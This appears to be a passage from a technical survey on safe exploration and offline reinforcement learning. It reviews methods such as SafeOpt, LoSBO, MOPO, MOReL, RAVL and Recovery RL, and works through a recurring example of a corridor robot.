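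Unlike in SafeMDP, the agent here knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not where its actions lead, and the outcomes are partly random. It receives a list of analogies between state-action pairs. For any two pairs, the list matches up their possible next states and gives a number Δ that limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ in total. For two identical ropes, Δ is 0, so the agent can apply everything it learns on one to the other.

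The agent must also know a lower bound τ on the probability of every possible outcome of an action. Without such a bound, no number of successful practice walks could rule out a rare fall. If τ is 10% and a fall is possible, the chance of 44 walks without one is less than 1%. The method also requires that, for every action on the way back from a new state, the agent already has a safe analogous action with Δ no larger than τ/4. Any outcome that is possible on the real rope then has a probability of at least three quarters of τ on the practice rope, so the agent will see it with enough practice.

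Under these and some further assumptions, the algorithm, called ASE, is safe throughout its run with high probability. It also takes only a limited number of steps that are noticeably worse than the best safe policy. It explores only where the results could help show that a promising route is safe.

The researchers compared ASE with standard methods in two small simulated worlds, and ASE entered no unsafe states in either. In the first world, the agent jumped between islands surrounded by dangerous states. Three methods without safety rules entered an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states there, even though they used the same analogies to learn faster. In the second, a platform game, they averaged 83, 768 and 542. ASE also took far fewer poor actions than the other safe methods, which the researchers had made by adding the same safety rules to existing algorithms.

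Analogies between states could make recorded trajectories more useful, since a recording from a safe state may provide information about a dangerous one. But the algorithm relies on the analogies it is given without testing them in dangerous states. For example, practice on a low tightrope will not show the effect of wind if wind affects only the high one.

### Where does the smoothness constant come from?

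The most common objection to all these methods is that they rely on constants nobody knows. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how people use SafeOpt and similar methods in practice. (Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option using a probabilistic model such as a Gaussian process.) As far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the theoretical interval with a rule of thumb, typically two to four standard deviations. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for example, uses two standard deviations and also drops the Lipschitz constant.

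Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a random function, giving it the correct kernel, a Lipschitz constant 10% above the true one, and intervals of two standard deviations. In 2,862 of 10,000 runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe option. The kernel and Lipschitz constant were sound, so the intervals must have been too narrow.

Better formulas now often give intervals only slightly wider than the rules of thumb, but they still require a bound on the function's norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they know about a machine. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error, as in the corridor calculation. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe option to try next, so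 a bad kernel can slow the search but not make it unsafe.

A Lipschitz constant at least has a physical meaning. An engineer may be able to calculate from a beam's dimensions how quickly its strength can change, or measure this in a detailed simulation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes the first use of LoSBO on a real safety-critical problem. Estimating the constant from experiments is harder to justify because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those experiments already have to be safe. Passive data can help, since analysing past trajectories adds no risk, but they can only show that a proposed constant is too small.

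In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the norm from data during the search. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, computes their norms, and uses one of the highest as an upper bound on the true function's norm. As readings accumulate, the random functions grow closer to the true one and the bound gets tighter. In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low for only two.

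On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe options when the norm was guessed to be 1. With a guess of 25, it was so cautious that it did not find the best option in the time allowed. The new algorithm found the best option without trying any unsafe ones. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

The guarantee is weaker than this record suggests. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees that a whole run is safe with a probability of about 89%. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge is a prior belief about the function. This belief matters most near danger, where they expect functions to be least smooth. For example, a controller setting of 0.9999 may keep a machine stable while 1.0001 makes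 it unstable.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the readings, so that rough behaviour far away doesn't make it overcautious in a calm region. This speeds up exploration, but each region includes unvisited states, and the algorithm still has to assume that behaviour there is no rougher than the estimate from its random functions.

More recent work has not removed the problem. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), researchers have reported safety violations caused by wrongly chosen kernel settings, and it is not always clear how to choose these settings for an unknown function. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the unknown function differently, but it also needs an initial set of options known to be safe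 and assumptions that make the bounds valid.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) again relies on the Lipschitz constant, L. Its method, a successor to SafeMDP, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Adding a reading takes constant time, whereas with a Gaussian process the time grows with the cube of the number of readings. The error bound consists of a noise term, which shrinks with more readings, and a fixed term equal to L times the radius of the neighbourhood. The method expands the safe set more cautiously than its predecessors, so it needs more iterations.

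On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, the new method made no safety violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes made one. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time with the new method and 10.73 with the other. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the other, but the grid has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe, so the larger figure cannot be a count of distinct safe cells. The researchers reused L = 0.08 from an artificial grid instead of deriving it from the terrain's slopes. The run without violations is some evidence that this value was adequate on the route taken, but not that it holds for the whole map.

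### Abrupt hazards, misleading distances and many dimensions

Some dangers arise without a gradual decline in safety. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude hazards such as cliffs and rocks, which are either there or not, and hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next. On a grid, even a sudden drop has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it may be too large to be useful. If the margin could fall by 4 in a single metre, the reading of 3 at position 4 would guarantee safety for only the next 62 centimetres, which is less than one step.

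Sometimes a better measurement solves this. A robot that records only whether it has fallen gets no warning of a cliff, but one that measures its distance to the edge has a quantity that changes gradually as it approaches. The Mars experiment similarly defined safety by differences in height instead of by whether the rover had got stuck. This works only if someone knows in advance which quantity gives a warning, and some hazards have no such quantity, such as a rotten floorboard that looks and sounds like the others.

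All the calculations also depend on how distance is measured. If the corridor robot sometimes carries a heavy load, position 5 with the load may be less safe than position 6 without it. If distance is measured only in metres, the loaded and unloaded robot count as being in the same state, and a reading taken without the load would be used to certify a walk with it. Including the load in the state solves this, but someone must then decide how many kilograms count as much as one metre. In the platform game, Roderick and colleagues treated two situations as analogous only if the surface was of the same type, such as ice or sand, a rule the agent would not have discovered by itself. The same issue arises when an agent applies an adviser's answer about one state to similar states.

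Adding more features to the state makes the distance more meaningful but increases the amount of data needed. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons*, cite a classic result by Charles Stone on how fast any method can learn an unknown function from n noisy readings. In the worst case, the typical error shrinks no faster than

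n^(−p/(2p + m)),

where m is the number of dimensions and p measures smoothness, with p = 1 corresponding roughly to a Lipschitz function. Halving the error takes 8 times as many readings in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. Greater smoothness helps a lot. With p = 5, halving the error in ten dimensions takes only 16 times as many readings, but the agent then has to assume much more about a function that it has not seen. Safety is also more demanding than this rate implies, because the rate describes the average error over the data, and a single large error at the wrong state can cause an accident.

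Computation is another obstacle. SafeOpt checks every point on a grid, and a grid with ten values in each of eight dimensions has 100 million points. With a coarser grid, neighbouring points may be too far apart to infer the safety of one from the other. In experiments by Tokmak and colleagues, SafeOpt barely explored on simulated robots with six and eight adjustable parameters. Their method, which places a separate fine grid around each reading, improved the robots' performance without a safety violation. It started from a controller that was already safe and adjusted only those few parameters, which is a much smaller problem than certifying every state the robot might enter.

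## Can a learned model stand in for missing experience?

A learned model of the environment can also introduce regularity assumptions. Such a model, usually a neural network, takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next state. It learns from recorded transitions by supervised learning, so even a step that earned no reward provides a training example. The agent can then train in the model instead of the real environment.

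Most methods of this kind start from a recorded state, let the current policy choose an action, treat the model's prediction as the next state, and repeat this for k steps. The policy then trains on a mixture of predicted and recorded steps. In the corridor, the recordings show that a step forward adds one metre, so a model could easily predict the robot moving through positions 5 to 10. The predicted positions would probably be right, but the recordings contain no example of a floor giving way.

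### How errors grow

Each prediction in an imagined trajectory becomes the input for the next one, so errors accumulate. Suppose every prediction is off by at most e, and the environment can multiply the distance between two nearby states by up to L at each step. After H steps, the error can reach

e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With e = 1 centimetre and L = 1, the accumulated error is 10 centimetres after ten steps and 50 after fifty. With L = 1.2, it is 26 centimetres after ten steps and about 455 metres after fifty. Even these figures are optimistic, because a drifting trajectory soon leaves the region where the model is accurate to within e.

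Training makes the problem worse, because a policy that maximises reward in the model will find the places where the model predicts better outcomes than would really occur. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a learned model without any safeguard. The policies often did as well as those from the best earlier offline methods, but on three of four simulated robots their performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates.

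### MOPO: a price for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the agent leave the data but charge it for the model's uncertainty. The agent trains in the model with the reward

r_pen(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the size of the model's error and λ sets the price.

The justification starts from an exact formula for how far the return in the model differs from the real one:

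J_model(π) − J(π) = γ E_model[ Σ_t γ^t G(s_t, a_t) ].

Here G(s, a) is the average value of the next state according to the model, minus its average value in the real environment. An error in the model therefore matters only if it changes how good the next state is. Nobody can compute G without knowing the real environment, but it can be no larger than c · D(s, a), where D measures the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If u(s, a) is at least D(s, a) everywhere and λ = γc, then

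J(π) ≥ J_pen(π)

for every policy π, where J_pen is the return in the model with the penalised reward. The agent maximises a lower bound on its true return, so its real performance can be better than the model predicts but not worse. The final policy also does at least as well as any other policy, minus twice the total penalty that the other policy would pay.

The constant c comes from one of two assumptions. If no reward is larger than r_max, then c = r_max/(1 − γ), and D adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states. If the value function is Lipschitz with constant L_V, then c = L_V, and D measures how far the predicted states are from the true ones. Yu and colleagues prefer the first option because the Lipschitz assumption is generally impossible to verify from a fixed dataset. But the first option leads to large penalties. In the corridor, r_max is 10 and γ is 0.9,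 so λ is 90. A model that assigns 5% probability to a wrong next state would receive a penalty of 9, almost as large as the largest possible reward.

The penalty also measures uncertainty, which is different from danger. If every unrecorded step carried the same penalty, the robot would stop at position 4 when the penalty was above about 4.2 and walk to position 10 when it was lower. No penalty would make it stop at 7, because the reward keeps rising after that and doesn't account for the cracked floor. The lower bound is on the return, so it guarantees a limit on harm only if the reward already accounts for that harm.

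All of this assumes that u bounds the real error. In practice, Yu and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of models that learn separately from the same data. Each model predicts an average next state and a spread of possible ones, and u is the widest spread in the ensemble. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a setting to tune. The two corridors from the start show why a guarantee is hard to get. An estimate computed from the recordings is the same in both, so an estimate large enough to cover the collapse at position 5 in one corridor is equally large at position 5 in the other.

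MOPO can nevertheless learn useful behaviour outside the data. In one test, the recordings came from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 on the new task, while MOPO averaged 4,017 with its penalty and 2,971 without it. In another test, a four-legged robot had learned to run straight ahead and now had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded score of 2,312, and the version without the penalty scored 14.

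### MOReL: stopping where the model is unsure

Kidambi and colleagues draw a hard line instead. Their method, MOReL, classifies a state and action as known if it can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α, and as unknown otherwise. It then changes the model as follows:

- After a known pair, the next state follows the model's prediction and the agent receives the usual reward.
- After an unknown pair, the agent moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives −κ at every step.

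With κ set to the largest possible reward, R_max, a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return only by an amount that shrinks as α and the error in the estimated starting states shrink. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

(2 R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

where T is the time at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. If R_max is 10, γ is 0.9 and this happens after 50 steps, the loss is at most about 1. In the corridor, even the best safe policy takes an unknown step after only four moves. The bound is then about 131, which is useless because that policy earns only 47. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

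The practical version also replaces the guarantee with an estimate. It trains four models and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. But models trained on the same recordings can agree and still be wrong. For example, all four could predict an uneventful step onto position 8.

On the benchmark tasks, the return in the pessimistic model stayed close to the real return and never substantially exceeded it, as the theory predicts. MOReL also had the highest score on 5 of 12 D4RL datasets, more than any other method in the comparison. Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer penalty may help because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the trajectory at the first uncertain step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also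 ends imagined trajectories at uncertain steps, but it assigns zero reward afterwards instead of a large negative one. Zero reward discourages the agent only if it could otherwise expect a positive return.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Both theories treat the agent as if it could practise in the model for as long as it liked. In practice, many methods stop each imagined trajectory after a few steps to limit the growth of errors. (MOReL is a partial exception. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its developers claim that it doesn't need severely shortened trajectories.)

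In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. With no model uncertainty, the uncertainty penalties vanish, and all methods that rely on them become the same algorithm. If model errors had been the only problem, performance should have improved. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, with RAVL, the fix Sims and colleagues propose. Each figure is an average over three D4RL datasets, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

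| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to what they call edge-of-reach states. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of an imagined trajectory, but no policy can reach it earlier.

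Suppose imagined trajectories in the corridor start at recorded positions and last two steps, and the model is perfect. Starting from position 4, the robot can reach 5 after one step and 6 after two. At position 5 it still has a step left, so it can try different actions there and learn what they are worth. At position 6 the trajectory always ends. Position 6 therefore appears in the training data as a next state, but never as a state in which the robot acts. The target for stepping forward from 5 is

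reward + γ max_a Q(6, a),

and training never updates any of the values Q(6, a).

If the network overvalues position 6, bootstrapping carries the error back to every earlier position. More imagined trajectories don't help, because they all end on arrival at 6. The error at 6 would stay the same size in a lookup table, but in a neural network, raising the value at 5 can also raise the untrained estimate at 6, which raises the next target for 5. If γ is 0.9 and each increase of 1 at position 5 adds 1.2 at position 6, each round multiplies the error by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the values grow without limit.

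A model lets the agent try actions that the recordings lack, but cutting trajectories short creates states where the agent can't try any. This is the model-based counterpart of the bootstrapping error described earlier.

The model's rewards support this explanation. During training, value estimates grew beyond 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require predicted rewards of about 100 million per step. In three datasets that Sims and colleagues checked, the model's average reward per step was between 2.4 and 4.9, almost the same as in the real environment.

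An experiment in a simple two-dimensional world gives more direct evidence. The agent trained with the true dynamics, but on trajectories of 10 steps rather than the full episode's 30. Its value estimates exploded, and its final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The researchers then solved the problem by correcting the values at edge-of-reach states only, which affected 0.4% of the states in training.

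Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had been working largely by accident, because a model tends to be least certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, since the correlation between MOPO's penalty and a measure that detects edge-of-reach states was between 0.27 and 0.49 across three datasets. They also point out that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks, so model errors may matter more in other environments.

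### RAVL: pessimism about values

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on the model's uncertainty and trains an ensemble of value networks instead. Each network learns from the target

r + γ min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′)),

the lowest estimate in the ensemble. Where the networks have had training, they roughly agree, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state they have had none, and they tend to disagree. If three networks value position 6 at 50, 80 and 110, the target uses 50. An additional term in the training loss keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

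As the table shows, RAVL works about equally well with learned and true dynamics, which matters because models will keep improving. But it does not correct errors in the model or guarantee that the lowest estimate is low enough. In experiments with camera images, RAVL worked better when combined with an uncertainty penalty.

### Imagining hundreds of steps

A different remedy is to make the imagined trajectories much longer. If the agent adds up H predicted rewards before it uses a value estimate, the target is

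r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q(s_H, a_H).

When γ is 0.99, overestimating the value of a rollout's final state by 100 raises the target by 95 if the rollout is 5 steps long, but by less than 1 if it is 500 steps long. The longer rollout's target depends mostly on the model's rewards, so the model must remain accurate for longer.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an algorithm called NEUBAY, which has no uncertainty penalty. NEUBAY trains 100 models and uses one of them for each imagined trajectory. The trajectory ends when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Layer normalisation limits how far the predicted state can move at each step, which keeps errors from exploding. On most tasks, at least a quarter of the imagined trajectories ran for 64 to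 512 steps or longer.

Trajectory length strongly affected performance. When trajectories stopped at the level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were again far too high. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation, although the new algorithm differs from the earlier ones in many other ways.

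The comparison with pessimistic methods is mixed. On the same 12 datasets, MOPO averaged 70.3 and the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets and did well when the data were poor or fairly varied, but it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour. For a hopping robot with data from a moderately good policy, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is the usual practice, but it may not be acceptable where a bad policy can do harm.

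NEUBAY also has a different goal, which is to maximise the average return over all the models that fit the data. It remembers what has happened so far, so it can experiment after deployment. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the other. A strongly pessimistic agent always plays the first machine. NEUBAY would try the second one briefly and keep playing it if it paid better. A few bad plays do little harm, but in the corridor the same approach could lead the robot to test an unknown stretch of floor by stepping onto it. A later section discusses whether an agent may learn about unvisited states this way during deployment.

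*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of predictions instead. Its model takes ten actions at once and predicts the state ten steps later, so a trajectory of 100 steps needs only ten predictions. The method, MAC, does not penalise the reward for uncertainty either. It limits unfamiliar behaviour by considering only action sequences that resemble recorded ones, much as batch-constrained Q-learning does with single actions.

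With datasets of 100 million steps, MAC solved 99% of the trials in a long puzzle task and 30% in a task with many cubes, while MOPO and MOBILE solved none. But when a humanoid robot had to cross a giant maze, every model-based method, including MAC, scored zero, while the best method without a model reached 82%. Park and colleagues attribute the model-based failures mainly to the feet touching the ground, where a tiny change in position can abruptly change what happens next. Smoothness assumptions are least reliable when small changes have such abrupt effects.

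### Reusing the model's own errors

Some methods from 2026 state more explicitly what they assume when they create new experience. Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus random noise. They fit a model f to the data and record its error on each recorded transition:

residual_i = s′_i − f(s_i, a_i).

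To imagine a step, the algorithm adds a randomly chosen residual to the model's prediction. If three recorded steps forward covered 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres and the model predicts 1.0, the residuals are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. From position 4, the robot would land at 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1, each a third of the time. This produces states that were never recorded, but it assumes the noise is the same everywhere. If the floor became slippery after position 4, the imagined trajectories would not show it.

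For their guarantee, Zhu and Yu assume that the cost of each step changes with the state at a rate of at most L_c, and that the dynamics multiply the distance between states by at most L_f. They also require γ L_f < 1. The value function then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_c / (1 − γ L_f).

With γ = 0.9 and L_c = 1, this is 10 when L_f is 1 and 100 when L_f is 1.1. The requirement fails once L_f reaches about 1.11.

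Zhu and Yu present it as an advantage that the data need not cover every state and action, but their theorem in effect replaces that requirement with an assumption about the model. It assumes that, with enough data, the model's predictions become accurate for all states and actions at once. This can happen without full coverage if the dynamics have a simple known form, such as a linear one. But the model can't become accurate in both of our corridors if a collapsing floor changes where the robot ends up, because the recordings from the two corridors are identical.

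In a test on a noisy version of the pole-balancing task, the method did better in the real environment than one that used the model's predictions without residuals. The simpler method earned more reward during training but performed poorly afterwards, which suggests it had relied on a world without noise. The theorem probably doesn't cover this test, because at the γ of 0.99 used here it requires L_f to stay below about 1.01, and small differences in the angle of an unstable pole grow quickly.

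### Shortcuts through recorded trajectories

*Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch, 2026) describes a way to create new steps without learning a model of the dynamics. It covers positioning tasks, such as aligning a camera lens, where the existing controller reaches its target by a long, indirect route. The method adds up several recorded movements and treats the sum as one action. If a machine moved 3 millimetres right and then 4 up, the new record is a single diagonal movement of 5 millimetres to the same place.

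The real machine may not land exactly there. The method therefore assumes that the placement error is at most L_p times the total length of the combined movements. With L_p = 0.1, the diagonal movement could miss by up to 0.7 millimetres. Let g be the target position, and let the reward at each step be minus the distance to it. If the controller gets closer to the target at every step and its value function V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then jumping from state s_i to a later state s_j is certain to help when

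γ V(s_j) − V(s_i) − ‖s_j − g‖ ≥ (γ L_V + 1) · L_p · (total length of the movements).

The left side is the benefit of skipping the intermediate steps, and the right side is the largest loss a misplacement could cause. If the machine responds exactly linearly to movements, L_p is zero and every such shortcut helps.

In simulations, adding shortcuts generally improved conservative Q-learning, but it failed in a setting where the machine's response changed abruptly from one position to another. The researchers set the allowance for placement errors to zero in every experiment, so the results don't test the theorem's condition.

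Shortcuts add new actions between recorded states, but each one is supposed to end at a state the controller has already visited. In the corridor, a shortcut could take the robot from 2 to 4 in one movement, but not to 5. Shortcuts may also pass through places the controller avoided. If a machine took a detour around an obstacle, a shortcut that adds up its movements leads straight into the obstacle.

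## How can an agent learn about danger from data with few accidents?

When a machine detours around an obstacle, its recordings contain no collision with it. A more careful behaviour policy therefore produces trajectories with less information about the boundary between safe and harmful states.

Offline constrained learning usually estimates future cost from the recordings to keep it within the safety budget. If every recorded cost is zero, an estimate of zero everywhere fits the data, and the budget rules nothing out. In the corridor, such an estimate would assign no cost to position 8.

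Rare accidents can also be missing from the data by chance. Even 1,000 episodes without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 0.3% per episode (with 95% confidence), and only for the policy that produced the data.

### When it is too late to brake

Some states are harmless themselves but lead to harm whatever the agent does next. Suppose the corridor robot has wheels and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. At speed v, it needs v²/4 metres to stop. If it is at position 4 and moving at 3 metres per second, it needs 2.25 metres and can stop at 6.25, where the floor holds. If it is moving at 4 metres per second from the same position, it needs 4 metres. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it reaches position 7 one second later, still moving at 2 metres per second, and cracks the floor.

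Now suppose a supervisor catches the robot at position 4 whenever it is going that fast. The recording ends with the robot on sound floor, at a cost of zero. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states "safe-yet-infeasible" and point out that such interventions leave them in the data. If a policy learns to copy the approach, no supervisor will be there to catch the robot.

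To define these states exactly, let h(s) be positive if state s violates the safety limit, and zero or negative otherwise. The feasibility value of a state is

V_h(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t), starting from s₀ = s.

V_h(s) is the worst violation the agent will experience from state s if it does everything it can to avoid one. A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. If h is the position minus 7, a robot at position 4 is in a feasible state at 3 metres per second, where the value is −0.75, but not at 4 metres per second, where it is +1. To compute these values, the agent needs to know where h becomes positive, and accident-free recordings don't show that.

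### Training on labelled failures

If the data include labelled failures, the agent can trace them back to the states that led there. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, do this with a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure:

Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ_risk E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ].

Here c(s) is 1 in a failure state, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. The agent first practises where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. When it later learns a new task, it rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε.

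The estimate of an action's danger depends on what the agent does next. If risky early policies produced the data, even a cautious action can look dangerous because risky ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore use the critic to filter out the riskiest actions and train it on the behaviour that remains.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a second policy. A task policy, which learns only to earn reward, proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is at most ε, the agent takes it. Otherwise, a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce the estimated risk, chooses a different one.

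The researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy beforehand on failures they deliberately caused. They steered simulated robots into the nearest wall and made a gripper's movements erratic near blocks it could knock over. For the block task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation.

Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method on six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, though each method had only three runs on the robot. Most of the competing methods used a critic trained on the same failures, so the advantage did not come from the data alone.

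Training beforehand was nonetheless essential on the block task, where performance fell sharply without it. Performance fell much less when the critic and recovery policy were trained beforehand but stopped learning afterwards. The method still worked well with only 1,000 recorded steps, which would include about 18 violations at the same rate.

The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. On the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent could not escape it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had missed the danger.

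Discounting can make the recovery policy start too late, even when the critic is accurate. In one navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. A failure that is certain to happen in five steps then has a value of 0.33, which activates the recovery policy, but at six steps the value is only 0.26. If the corridor robot took ten steps per second and approached position 7 at 4 metres per second, it would start braking with about 2 metres left, but it needs 4 metres to stop. A higher γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting it too high makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

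### Inferring the risky steps from whole trajectories

Recognising a bad trajectory is often easier than labelling the cost of every step in it. For example, a driving record may show that someone ran a red light, but not assign a cost to each movement of the wheel. The learner then has to work out which steps made the trajectory bad.

Suppose the corridor data include one run to position 8 that someone has marked as undesirable, and many unmarked runs to position 4. The positions up to 4 appear in both kinds of run, so they are probably not the problem. Positions 5 to 8 appear only in the marked run, so the data don't show which one of the four is harmful. An unmarked run to position 7 would suggest that it is position 8.

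Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, start by sorting recorded trajectories by total cost and reward. Safe trajectories with high rewards count as desirable. Unsafe trajectories count as undesirable, and so do safe ones with very low rewards. The method then gives each trajectory the score

score = α Σ_t γ^t log[ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ],

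where π is the policy in training, π_ref imitates the whole dataset, and α sets the scale. A logistic function converts the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. For example, if π is twice as likely as π_ref to take each of three actions, the score is log 8 (with α = 1 and no discounting) and the probability is 8/9. Training adjusts π so that these probabilities match the labels. Actions common to both groups are pushed in both directions, while actions found mainly in undesirable trajectories become less likely.

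Gong and colleagues tested the method on 38 tasks from DSRL, a standard collection of datasets for offline safe learning. The table gives average reward and cost, scaled so that a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Group of tasks | Imitating all data (reward, cost) | Imitating safe data (reward, cost) | Trajectory classification (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.92 |
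| BulletGym | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.42, 2.06 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.55 |

Training only on undesirable trajectories produced very low rewards and, on one task, a very high cost. A policy can avoid a recorded mistake in many ways, some of which lead to other mistakes.

Gong and colleagues still need the total reward and cost of each trajectory. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, remove even these. Their method receives a large set of mostly successful trajectories with varying levels of safety, and a small set that someone has marked as unsafe. A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1, and C(τ) is the discounted total for a trajectory τ. If τ_N is a marked trajectory and τ_U comes from the large set, the model's probability that τ_N is the more costly one is

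exp C(τ_N) / [ exp C(τ_N) + exp C(τ_U) ].

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 88%. Training raises it across many pairs of short segments, so steps typical of marked trajectories receive higher costs. Another term in the loss gives neighbouring steps similar internal representations. The final policy imitates the large set but avoids actions with a high predicted future cost.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) describes an earlier method by the same researchers that treats the problem as multiple instance learning, where labels apply to groups of examples instead of single ones.

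On six DSRL tasks, the 2026 method was about as safe as an algorithm with access to the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that it improved on the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. According to the extended version of *OSIL* (2026), each task had 50 marked trajectories, and performance declined gradually on the one task where the researchers tried fewer. The learned costs matched the true totals well on three tasks but only partly on the other three.

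In another test, the marked set included unsuccessful trajectories as well as unsafe ones, so it contained fewer examples of dangerous behaviour. Neither this method nor its competitors learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. According to the paper, if an important kind of unsafe behaviour is missing from the marked set, the agent may not learn to avoid it.

### Describing the danger in words

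When the data contain almost no failures, information about the hazard has to come from somewhere else. Xue and colleagues use a written description. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the recorded transitions.
2. Ask a language model to turn a description of the hazard into a cost function, with instructions to be stricter than the description.
3. Check the function against up to 100 unsafe examples, all of which it should flag, and against the safe data, of which it should flag only a limited share. If it fails, ask for another version.
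4. Simulate short trajectories from recorded states, adding noise to the actions, and keep those that end in a violation.
5. Use these to estimate which states are feasible, and pass the result to an existing offline safe learning algorithm.

In the corridor, the dynamics model would learn how the robot moves and brakes, and the description would specify that the floor is weak beyond position 7. The method would then simulate the robot from position 4 at 4 metres per second, find that it always crosses position 7, and classify the starting state as infeasible.

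The stricter cost function limits the effect of model errors. If its boundary is at 6.5, the braking robot reaches that boundary after 0.8 seconds instead of 1, so the model has fewer steps to predict. The first theorem about the method assumes that the ensemble always includes the true dynamics, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. A second theorem allows for errors, but its guarantee weakens as the number of steps before the violation grows.

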